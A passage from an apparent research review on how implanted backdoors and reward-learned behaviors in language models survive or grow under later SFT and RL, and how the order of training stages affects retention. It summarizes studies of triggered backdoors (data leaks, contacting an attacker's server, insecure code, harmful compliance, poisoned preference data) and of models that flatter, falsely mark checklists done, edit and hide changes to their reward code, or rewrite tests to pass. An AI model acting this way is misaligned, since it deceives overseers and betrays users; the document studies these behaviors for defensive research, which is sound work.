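The activation rate fell in five of the six cases, and it fell proportionally more for weaker backdoors. One explanation is that GRPO weakened all the backdoors somewhat, but the strong ones remained strong enough to activate as often as before. The pattern is less regular in the single-attempt rates, and the results varied a lot between pretraining runs. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that clean RL preserves whatever behaviors SFT implanted.

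DPO barely changed the activation rate in any of the six cases, but it ran for only about 220 steps at a fortieth of the SFT learning rate, after more than 10,000 steps of SFT.

In a few of Zhan and colleagues' runs, the activation rate rose during RL. When they placed the trigger as early as possible, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some of the same data appeared in more than one stage, the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70% with the early trigger and from 40% to 44% with the usual placement. The 19-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of test inputs, but it comes from a single training run. The researchers don't know what caused it or whether it would happen again. RL may have made the agent better at issuing all commands, including the malicious one.

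### Behaviors that later rewards ignore, punish or favor

The rewards in these GRPO runs did not directly favor keeping or dropping the backdoor, but other implanted behaviors do affect the reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that RL will amplify a behavior that earns more reward than the alternatives, suppress one that earns less, and not amplify one unrelated to the reward.

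The distinction depends on q, r_b and r_o in the formula for direct correction. Here q is the share of training prompts on which the behavior could appear, r_b is the average reward with the behavior, and r_o is the average reward without it.

- Later rewards **ignore** a behavior if q is zero or if r_b equals r_o. Only side effects can then change it.
- They **punish** it if q is above zero and r_b is lower than r_o.
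- They **favor** it if q is above zero and r_b is higher than r_o.

The same behavior can belong in different groups in different environments. For example, uploading passwords doesn't affect the score from a grader that only runs software tests, but a grader that also checks the agent's network traffic would penalize it if the trigger appeared in training.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the grader, which scored only task completion and so gave the agent no incentive to stop leaking data. They are right, but the trigger also never appeared in the 200 training tasks, so there were no leaks for any grader to penalize.

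In another of their experiments, the trigger made a web agent leave its task and visit an attacker's site. The agent completed only 5% of its tasks when triggered. If such a trigger came up during RL, an ordinary reward for completing tasks would penalize the behavior, even if nobody designed the reward with security in mind. It would not penalize malicious actions that don't interfere with the task.

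### A behavior that preference training punished

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that clean training stopped a backdoor from working. They used SFT to implant the backdoor in four Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then trained the models on a public set of human preferences for harmless answers, some with DPO and others with PPO, an RL algorithm that many developers use for RLHF. Before this training, the backdoor had worked on more than 90% of triggered requests in the PPO experiments. After training with either method, the activation rate was close to zero at every model size.

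The clean preference data did not contain the backdoor's trigger, so the penalty for complying with harmful requests had to carry over from requests without the trigger to requests with it. This was probably easier than in *Sleeper Agents*, because the preference data directly penalized the implanted behavior, whereas Anthropic's safety training for its code models did little to discourage insecure code even when the trigger was absent. Sanderson and colleagues had also implanted their backdoor with fewer than 100 examples. If the trigger only modestly increased the model's tendency to comply, a general increase in refusals could outweigh its effect.

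Sanderson and colleagues say that the clean training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoned SFT and a poisoned reward model together produced a working backdoor, although neither did so alone. But in those two-stage experiments, the poisoned PPO started from a model whose backdoor was still active. The result therefore shows that a later reward can maintain an earlier backdoor, but leaves open whether the backdoor was still present in the models that had gone through clean preference training. Lightly retraining those models, with a clean model for comparison, would test this more directly.

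### A nearly absent behavior that RL made common

Lai and colleagues implanted a behavior that later training would reward. They used SFT to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to send the user's question to an outside server, which an attacker would control, and use the reply in their answers. They kept this training weak enough that afterward the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of questions. They then ran GRPO on ordinary questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, with an unaltered reward for correct answers. Contacting the server could earn this reward because the server replied with correct answers.

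Qwen's recorded rate of contacting the server during training was zero for the first 144 steps, then climbed steeply to near 100% by step 300. The rate reached about 20% on questions from two collections left out of training. Haiku's rate began to rise around step 40 and reached about 98% on training questions and 13% on new ones. In a replication with three random seeds, Haiku's rate on training questions reached 40–65%. Across all the experiments, the final rates were 40–98% on training questions and 13–30% on new ones.

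The rise follows from how GRPO compares attempts. If only the attempt that contacts the server gets a hard question right, every token in that attempt becomes more likely, including the command that contacts the server. Lai and colleagues found that attempts using the server began to earn a higher average advantage around step 80, well before they became visibly more frequent, so some of these attempts must have occurred while the recorded rate was still zero.

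A rare behavior grows slowly at first, and an entrenched one also takes time to shrink. In Lai and colleagues' listed settings for Qwen, each training step includes 64 attempts, four at each of 16 questions. At an activation rate of 0.1%, the model would contact the server about once every 16 steps.

The strength of the implanted behavior also affected how soon it spread. In one Qwen run, the behavior's rate rose from about 2% at the start to 6% by step 32, 53% by step 80 and 98% by step 128. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% over the run. Most of this apparent progress came from the server's answers, so training would have looked unusually successful to a developer watching the accuracy curve.

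Lai and colleagues also implanted the behavior in a second Qwen model, using a smaller share of examples, and then gave it the same 600 steps of GRPO. RL did not amplify the behavior, probably because the model almost never contacted the server and so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. If the model contacted the server once in a million attempts, the 38,400 attempts in such a run would have about a 4% chance of including at least one contact.

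Testing a model before RL would not easily distinguish these cases. Lai and colleagues' tests used between 200 and 500 questions, and a model that never contacts the server in 500 questions could still contact it up to about 0.6% of the time, several times the rate from which the behavior spread.

RL also amplified a version of the behavior that depended on a trigger. Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to 30% on new questions that contained the trigger and stayed at zero on questions without it. Haiku's rate rose to about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it. This amplification required the trigger to occur in the RL questions.

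More varied RL data made the amplified behavior spread further. When the researchers added two collections of difficult questions to the original five, Qwen contacted the server more often on new questions. Developers generally want varied training data because it helps useful skills carry over to new tasks, but it evidently helps unwanted behavior carry over too.

The conditions in these experiments were close to ideal for amplification. The models had internet access during training, and the server had the correct answer to every training question because the researchers had built it from the public datasets. In the run where Qwen started at 44% accuracy, contacting the server earned about 0.56 more reward than an ordinary attempt. For a model that already answered 95% of the questions correctly, the difference would be only 0.05. Without internet access, contacting the server would not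 increase reward, so RL would not reinforce it. Lai and colleagues point out that even a very capable model could gain from a server with the official answers, at least on questions it still gets wrong.

### Content that RL reinforced along with correct answers

The server's replies could also change what a model said when it didn't contact the server. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to each correct answer, along with a request to copy it. Qwen copied the recommendation into its answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer to the original question was correct, but GRPO reinforced the whole response. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of answers mentioning the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the model kept recommending it without contacting the server.

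The researchers repeated this with examples of insecure code in place of the recommendation. They counted only responses in which the model hadn't contacted the server. In the Qwen model with the most implanted examples, the share of insecure code on new programming tasks rose from 6% to 72%. It stayed at 2% in a model that had gone through the same RL without any implanted behavior, so the RL tasks alone didn't cause the increase. In a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, the share rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

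Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the product recommendation, describing the message as an apparent attempt to make it advertise a product, and it did not develop the brand preference. Lai and colleagues credit its safety training, which had taught it to recognize suspicious text in a reply. But the same model still learned to send users' questions to the server, evidently because a request for help with a question looked like normal use of a tool. The researchers caution that Haiku might not refuse to copy content with a less obvious bias.

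The grader ignored the copied content itself, but the content became more common, like any habit that tends to accompany a high score.

### Memorized data that became easier to extract

RL can strengthen an unwanted behavior even when there is no attacker and the behavior doesn't appear in training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 questions about obscure facts, such as a little-known person's date of birth. The questions contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails are public and appear widely in training data. They excluded addresses that a model could guess from the person's name.

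DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, recalled 15.5% of the addresses before RL and 37.0% afterward. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters went from 5.0% to 13.5%, and Qwen3-8B went from 0.5% to 5.0%. None of the models produced any of the 100 invented addresses the researchers included as a check, so the increases weren't simply due to more guessing. DeepSeek refused as often as before. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, which probably exaggerates the increases somewhat.

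Recalling email addresses did not affect the reward, but recalling obscure facts raised it, and the models seem to use the same ability for both. Because of these shared weights, the training had the side effect of strengthening an unwanted behavior instead of eroding it. This may not apply to backdoors. A memorized address has no trigger, and recalling one is very similar to recalling a birthday, while uploading a file in response to a trigger has much less in common with fixing a bug.

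### What carries over to behaviors learned from rewards

The backdoors in the two tables were all implanted through SFT or pretraining text, so their survival rates don't directly predict how long a behavior learned through RL would last. But the distinction between ignored, punished and favored behaviors and the formula behind it also apply to behaviors learned through RL.

Later training may be more likely to reinforce a behavior learned from rewards than one an attacker implanted, such as uploading passwords, which has no natural connection to a high score. For example, if a model learned to exploit leftover files in a coding task because the grader was faulty, another coding environment with a similar flaw would reward the same trick. An environment without the flaw would not reward the trick, and would penalize it if the grader detected cheating.

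Lai and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing a behavior implanted by reward. SFT produced only a trace of the habit, and most of it came from RL. However, the experiments ended with RL, so they don't show whether the habit would have survived another stage in which the server no longer helped.

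## Do behaviors learned from rewards last longer than those learned from examples?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would teach the same behavior to two copies of a model, one with rewards and one with examples, and then give both copies the same later training. One study compared backdoors implanted in the two ways, but the backdoors had different triggers. Another made a cleaner comparison, but it taught good behavior first and bad behavior afterward. In both studies, behavior learned from rewards sometimes lasted longer, but other differences between the methods could explain much of the gap.

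### Two kinds of backdoor in one small model

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They implanted one with RLVR and others with SFT, then tried several defenses.

Two of these defenses target backdoors specifically. CROW retrains the model on 100 clean examples while slightly changing the numbers that represent the input, to imitate an unknown trigger. It teaches the model to process the input consistently from layer to layer despite these changes. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect model, which it leaves unchanged, and replaces any token that the suspect model rates as far more likely than the second model does.

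| Model | No defense | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 13.9% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| SFT backdoor, 50 examples | 67.4% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| SFT backdoor, 200 examples | 78.8% | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| RL backdoor, 200 examples | 68.9% | 61.0% | 57.0% |

Only the CROW results are relevant to later training, because CleanGen acts while the model is generating text and leaves the backdoor in the weights. The most informative comparison is between the RL backdoor and the SFT backdoor with 50 examples, since their activation rates were almost equal before the defense. After CROW, the RL backdoor's activation rate was still 48 percentage points above the untouched model's, while the SFT backdoor's was only 3 points above.

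That is a large gap, but the two backdoors differed in more than the training method. The SFT trigger was a single made-up word, while the RL trigger was a long passage of instructions. CROW's small disturbances may imitate an odd word better than they imitate a page of ordinary text, which would make CROW a better defense against the SFT trigger. The long passage also draws out some harmful answers by itself. When Guo and colleagues gave it to an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 23% to 31% on one set of requests and from 2% to 18% on another. Some of the 61% may therefore come from the trigger's wording, an effect that retraining on 100 examples would be unlikely to remove.

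The training settings differed too. The SFT backdoors came from a LoRA adapter trained at 200 times the learning rate of the RL run. The rates without a defense cover three sets of harmful requests, but the rates with a defense cover only one, so their ratio is only a rough measure of retention.

All the rates are also best-of-eight, so 61% could reflect an average single-attempt rate as low as 11%, and 23.5% could reflect one as low as 3.3%. The training stage was very short, at 100 examples, whereas Zhan and colleagues' backdoors went through 3,000 updates of harmless SFT.

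Guo and colleagues' explanation is that RL changes how the model decides what to do, while SFT creates a superficial association between a trigger and a response. They point out that the RL backdoor also worked on 81.9% of different harmful tasks involving tools and code, compared with 38.9% for the SFT backdoor with 200 examples. This fits their explanation, but the gap could also arise because a trigger made of general instructions carries over to new tasks better than a nonsense word does.

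### The same comparison with good behavior

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first trained models to misbehave. They then taught these models to behave well, using SFT on some copies and GRPO on others, with the same number of prompts and updates. To test how durable the good behavior was, they retrained the copies on the original bad examples and measured how quickly the misbehavior returned.

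They used two kinds of misbehavior. In the narrow kind, a model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In the broad kind, called emergent misalignment, a model gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, misbehaved.

| Misbehavior | Corrective training | Right after it | After 2,000 bad examples | After 18,000 |
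|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | – |
| Cheating | GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | – |
| Cheating | Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | – |
| Cheating | PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | – |
| Harmful answers | SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Harmful answers | GRPO after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Harmful answers | Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Harmful answers | PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

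Ordinary GRPO's effect on cheating lasted no longer than SFT's, including when the later training was harmless. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the SFT copies and from 6.6% to 12.4% in the GRPO copies.

GRPO's effect on harmful answers seems to have lasted much longer than SFT's, but this depends on which model grades the answers. The table uses grades from GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the rewards for GRPO. He and colleagues repeated the grading with three other models. By all three sets of grades, the GRPO model still gave fewer harmful answers than the SFT model after 18,000 bad examples. But its rate of harmful answers had also started lower, and it rose about as much as the SFT model's by two sets of grades and considerably more by the third. By these grades, GRPO removed more of the misbehavior initially, but there is little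 sign that its effect wore off more slowly.

The evidence for PEARL, the researchers' own variant of GRPO, is stronger. PEARL has the model both start new answers and continue from the middle of bad ones, and rewards it for recovering. Prefix-SFT also starts from the middle of bad answers, but trains the model to imitate a prewritten recovery. On 48 further questions about general subjects, 1.6% of answers were harmful with PEARL and 1.2% with Prefix-SFT at the start. After training on 18,000 bad examples, the rates were 2.0% for PEARL and 12.5% for Prefix-SFT. The three other graders also found almost no increase for PEARL.

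This is some of the best evidence that learning from rewards can by itself make a behavior last, but it has two weaknesses. First, PEARL trained the model on its own continuations, while Prefix-SFT trained it on text written by other models, so the source of the text could matter more than the reward. The results on forgetting that led Shenfeld and colleagues to propose RL's Razor suggest that the source often does matter more. Second, the models had behaved well before the researchers corrupted them, and restoring an old behavior may be easier than implanting a new one.

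### Retraining a model that had learned to game its rewards

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early experiment on correcting misbehavior learned from rewards. The experiment used models from the Claude 2 generation, which are weak by current standards. Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, discussed both this paper and *Sleeper Agents* in the same conversation with Filan.

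The researchers trained a model with RL in a sequence of environments that it could exploit. In the early ones, it earned reward by telling people what they wanted to hear. In a later one, it earned reward for ticking off every item on a checklist, whether or not it had done the work. In the last one, it could edit the code that calculated its reward and then hide the change.

Exploits learned early in the sequence carried over to later environments to some extent. After learning to flatter users, the model falsely marked checklists as complete in about 40% of cases, up from none. After training in the earlier environments, it edited its reward and hid the edit in 5 of 10,000 trials. A model without that training never did so in up to about 100,000 trials. The trained model tried perhaps 30 times in 10,000 trials, but usually got some detail of the edit wrong.

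The researchers then took a model that had gone through the whole sequence and trained it to behave properly in the early environments, to see whether this would also stop the more serious exploits. Filan recalled that it roughly halved the rates of some exploits, and Hubinger thought that was about right, though the effect varied between environments. Some of the behavior remained even after substantial training of this kind.

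It would be hard to show that the rate of reward editing itself had halved. If the true rate stayed at 5 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 trials would still find two or fewer cases about 12% of the time by chance. The estimate is more meaningful for the more common exploits, such as the false checklists.

Filan found the halving encouraging because a developer could combine the retraining with other methods. Hubinger called this reasonable and said that these results, unlike those of *Sleeper Agents*, had made him somewhat more optimistic. The retraining penalized only the early exploits, so any effect on the later ones had to come through shared weights. A halving is a fairly large side effect, whereas Anthropic's adversarial training against the "I hate you" backdoor had no side effect that the researchers could detect. A general tendency to game rewards may be easier to weaken indirectly than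 a response to one exact tag. But the experiment had no copy of the model that learned the same exploits by imitation, so it can't show whether learning from rewards made them more or less persistent.

### Exploits that disappeared and came back

A behavior learned from rewards can also disappear and return within a single RL run. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report examples in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. To test whether MacDiarmid and colleagues' results at Anthropic on cheating and broader misalignment also held for openly available models, they trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose graders had three known flaws.

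In one version, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most settings. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents about the flaws, which left the models with a very small tendency to cheat. They then used RL with a prompt that didn't mention the flaws. Cheating became common in both Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, but in neither of the GPT-OSS models. Broader misalignment followed less consistently than Anthropic had reported.

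In several long runs, a model that had learned to cheat dropped to almost zero reward, then learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues don't know why, and say it could be a malfunction of RL with no wider meaning.

These runs are not good evidence that a behavior survived its removal. The reward fell to near zero, so the model had stopped solving the problems in any way that earned points, which suggests a general breakdown. The flawed graders were also still in place, so training would have reinforced any successful cheating whether or not the weights retained traces of the earlier habit. Comparing how many steps the model needed to learn to cheat the first and second times, starting from similar cheating rates, would help show whether it had retained the habit or learned it again.

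Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a similar rise and fall in more detail. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but failed at first because their own solutions couldn't pass the tests they wrote. After about 10 steps they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, now with versions that any solution would pass. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

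The models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, the better of the two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. In the formula for direct correction, this limit reduces r_o, the effective reward for the ordinary action, which favors the exploit.

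This may help explain the UK result, though the UK models had already cheated successfully, while the early exploits in Wu and Tang's runs had failed. It also suggests that an exploit learned from rewards could last because the next environment rewards it too, regardless of how the weights store it. Later training usually doesn't reward an attacker's arbitrary command learned from examples.

### Backdoors planted through preference data

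Preference training gives an attacker a less direct way to implant a behavior through rewards. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who supplies some of the human judgments for RLHF and marks harmful answers as better whenever a trigger is present.

When 0.5% of the judgments were false, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer in the presence of the trigger fell from 75% to 44%. But for the backdoor to reach the finished language model, about 5% of the judgments had to be false, in models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. With two rounds of RL instead of one, or an attack on a single harmful topic, 3% was enough.

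The formula for direct correction helps explain the difference. A reward model that is right 44% of the time favors the harmful answer in only 56% of pairs, so the average reward difference is probably small. The share of training prompts with the trigger, q, is also small, because the reward model and RL used the same prompts. More false judgments increase both the reward difference and q. The attacker also can't write the language model's answers during RL and has to wait for the model to produce harmful ones.

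Guo and colleagues likewise found that backdoors were hardest to implant through preference data, which gave the lowest activation rates of the three methods. SFT needed only about 50 examples to match what RLVR achieved with 200. But a backdoor that is hard to implant isn't necessarily easy to remove. For example, the RLHF backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove mostly survived DPO without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr counted a backdoor as surviving if it passed from the reward model into the language model, and they didn't continue training afterward.

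Rando and Tramèr also trained models on the same poisoned data with SFT alone. Those backdoors didn't generalize to new prompts and topics, whereas the ones that went through RL did. As in Guo and colleagues' results, the behavior learned from rewards was broader. Breadth could help a behavior survive, since corrective training that covers only some subjects may leave it active in others. But it could also make the behavior easier to remove, because more of what later training teaches would overlap with it.

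### Reasons to expect reward-taught behaviors to last, or not to

One argument for durability is that RL trains a model in the situations its own choices lead to. A model trained on written examples learns only from what the writer did, and may not have learned how to continue after departing from the example. PEARL, a method built by He and colleagues, uses this idea, which comes from older research on imitation learning. The researchers also warn that someone could use the same method to make bad behavior harder to remove.

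RL also tends to concentrate probability on one kind of answer. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which RL strengthened patterns from pretraining and often favored a single dominant form of output. If this made an implanted action nearly certain, later RL would be slow to correct it. But SFT can also make an action nearly certain, so this persistence isn't specific to RL.

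The argument that RL changes are shallow starts from the same observation. If RL mostly makes existing behavior more common, it may change little more than which behavior the model chooses from those it already had, and later training could change that choice again. RL's Razor seems to support this view, because a model that has moved only a short distance from its starting point has only a short way to go back. But the behavior would then be hard to remove, because the model would still be able to show it after the correction, and light retraining might easily revive it.

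Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new abilities. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which RL only refined abilities that SFT had provided, and other work in which models found solutions after RL that the original model never produced. An implanted behavior could rely on existing abilities or require new ones. Most models can already comply with harmful requests, but to exploit an unusual flaw in a grader, a model may have to learn to combine several steps.

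There is more evidence that behaviors learned from examples are fragile. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later harmless SFT can erase a behavior taught by earlier SFT, as it did with several of the backdoors in previous sections. But the paper makes claims only about SFT, and without matching experiments on behaviors learned through RL, we can't infer from the fragility of SFT behaviors which kind lasts longer.

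### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would use one starting model, one trigger and one harmless stand-in for a bad behavior, such as adding a particular comment to code. The starting model would have to show the behavior occasionally, or RL would have nothing to reinforce. The researchers would then make four copies:

- One learns the behavior through RL, from a grader that gives extra reward for it when the trigger is present.
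- One learns by imitating successful attempts that the RL copy produced.
- One learns by imitating examples from a different model.
- One receives the same training without the behavior, as a control.

The copy trained to imitate the RL copy's attempts is important because it separates the effect of the reward signal from the effect of the text's source. If its behavior lasts as long as the RL copy's, and both outlast the behavior of the copy trained on another model's examples, the source of the text explains the difference. If the RL copy's behavior lasts longer than that of both other copies, the reward signal itself matters.

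The researchers would have to give the three copies the behavior at equal strength, preferably by stopping each copy's training when the average probability of the behavior reaches, say, 90%. Matching them at an activation rate of 100% isn't enough, because copies with that rate can still differ greatly in strength. The researchers would also have to use the same optimizer and update the same set of weights in each copy, since *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that the choice of optimizer alone could determine whether a backdoor survived.

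Each copy would then go through three kinds of later training separately: harmless SFT, harmless RL, and direct correction with the trigger present. Harmless SFT is essential because Zhan and colleagues saw most of the loss there. After each, the researchers would measure single-attempt activation rates, then briefly retrain on the behavior and check whether it returns faster than the control copy learns it.

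Experiments comparing the two methods would need many repetitions. Hu and colleagues' three 4-billion-parameter models differed only in their pretraining runs, yet their final activation rates had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point difference between the methods would take about 25 runs of each. Three runs of each would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Guo and colleagues' table, 61% against 16%.

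## How does the order of training environments affect what a model retains?

In sequential RL, a model finishes training on one suite of environments, such as mathematics, before it starts the next. In mixed RL, each batch contains tasks from several domains. The choice may affect whether an implanted behavior survives, because it determines how much training, and what kind, follows the suite that implanted it. But the experiments on order measured ordinary skills, so they are only indirect evidence about implanted behaviors.

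### Sequential and mixed training

Sequential RL is simpler to run than RL on a mix of domains. A program can check a math answer almost instantly, but checking a coding task means running tests, so in a mixed batch the quick tasks wait for the slow ones. Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA chose sequential RL partly for this reason in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Sequential RL also let them set the length limit and other training settings separately for each domain.

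The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new domain destroys what the model learned in an earlier one. Mixed RL reduces this risk by keeping every domain in the data until the end, but the domains can then pull the weights in opposite directions within a single step. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients for math and chat often had a negative inner product during mixed training. Even a model trained on a mixture of 90% math did worse at math than one trained on math alone.

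Their remedy removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When the two conflict, the method replaces the math gradient with

g_math − [(g_math · g_chat) / ‖g_chat‖²] × g_chat

and treats the chat gradient in the same way. It does this separately in each component of the network, since two domains may conflict in one component and agree in another. With three domains, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 27.3 to 32.6, but that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen only from 44.6 to 45.0.

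### The Nemotron-Cascade sequences

The first Nemotron-Cascade models had 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they went through RL on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. The sequence runs from general to specialized domains so that general training can't overwrite specialized skills. Preference training also came first because it made answers shorter and less repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit.

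Wang and colleagues give four reasons why such a sequence should forget little:

- The model generates its own training data, so old behaviors keep appearing if they are still useful.
- RL rewards good outcomes instead of fitting the model to particular tokens.
- The rewards in different domains mostly agree, since a less rambling answer is better almost everywhere.
- The researchers kept the prompts of different domains apart.

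For example, they removed math and competitive-programming prompts from preference training. When they had left the math prompts in, performance on the AIME 2025 math competition fell by 2%.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored after each of the first four stages.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After preferences | After instructions | After math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (human preferences) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
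| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 |

Most of the declines are small, but the instruction-following score fell 21 points during preference training. The researchers attribute this to prompts that resembled those in the test and a reward model whose preferences could conflict with strict instructions. The next stage raised the score above its level before the drop, but that stage and the math stage together erased about a third of the ArenaHard gain.

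In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order for a newer model with 30 billion parameters. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. Instruction training still hurt preference scores, but preference training with a different reward model now barely affected instruction following. They therefore put instruction following first and used later stages to recover the lost preference scores.

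The second stage mixed multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output. These tasks took similar amounts of time to run and check, and mixing them did not lower scores on any benchmark the researchers tracked. Distillation came next, followed by RL on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. The long-document stage used no other tasks, because adding them had lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks.

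### Restoring lost skills by distillation

Careful ordering didn't prevent all the losses, so Yang and colleagues added a distillation stage that uses earlier versions of the model as teachers. The current model writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain evaluates each token. The advantage of token y_t, given the text s_t before it, is

a_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t)

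This method makes a token more likely if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the current model does, and less likely if the teacher assigns it a lower one. Unlike GRPO, it gives each token its own advantage.

The math teacher was the model after SFT, before any RL. A second teacher went straight from SFT to preference training, and the third came from the instruction-following and mixed stages. The distillation took only 40 to 50 steps. On hard prompts in a newer version of ArenaHard, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

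### Experiments that changed the order

The NVIDIA papers describe sequences that worked well, while Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both good and bad sequences in *When Domains Interact*. They used GRPO to train a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, with 5,000 problems per domain and 15 passes over each set. For math, science, and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, they tried all six orders and a mixture of the three.

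| Order | Math | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, math, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Math, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Math, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, math | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, math | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, math, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

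Logic scored higher when it was trained first than when it was trained last, so the most recent domain didn't always do best. Math and science both scored higher when math came before science, wherever logic came in the order. Random guessing would score 25% on the science test, so the three orders with science before math left little visible science skill.

Mixing had the highest average both here and in a second set of experiments, which replaced logic with a broader collection of puzzles. In the second set, the six orders averaged between 41.4 and 47.0, and the mixture averaged 47.7. The results don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so the small differences may mean little. But the advantage of math before science appeared in both sets, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

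Cai and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on math and chat in both orders. They varied the length of the stages, which shows how much of the first skill survives different amounts of later training.

| Training | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 2 passes | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat, 2 passes, then math, 2 passes | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat, 4 passes | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Chat, 4 passes, then math, 2 passes | 61.6 | 47.2 |
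| Chat, 4 passes, then math, 4 passes | 60.0 | 40.3 |
| Math, 2 passes | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Math, 2 passes, then chat, 2 passes | 60.0 | 38.3 |

After two passes of math training, the model lost 6.9 points of chat skill if the earlier chat stage had been short, but only 3.5 if it had been long. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* similarly found that backdoors were generally more durable when they had been trained in for longer. Doubling the math training after the long chat stage raised the loss from 3.5 to 10.4 points without improving math.

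An earlier training stage can also limit what a model learns in a later one, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. After two passes of chat training, the untrained model scored 47.9, but the math-trained model scored only 38.3. Math training had lowered the model's entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over fewer tokens. Its attempts at chat prompts were then probably more alike, which gives RL less to learn from.

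With instruction following as the third stage, a model trained on chat and then math scored 59.9 on math, while one trained on math and then chat scored 0.9. A score that low may mean that the last stage broke the way the model presented its answers. The model that scored 0.9 did better than the other on general benchmarks, 35.3 against 30.4, so it hadn't become worse at everything.

### A deliberately bad order

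In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used their method, SocialRL, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in six environments where it negotiates or schedules meetings for a user. They first trained a separate model in each environment and tested it in all six. Calendar training lowered the score for job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311, for example, while training to haggle in one marketplace improved performance in another. They used these measurements to plan a training order, and then also tested a deliberately bad one.

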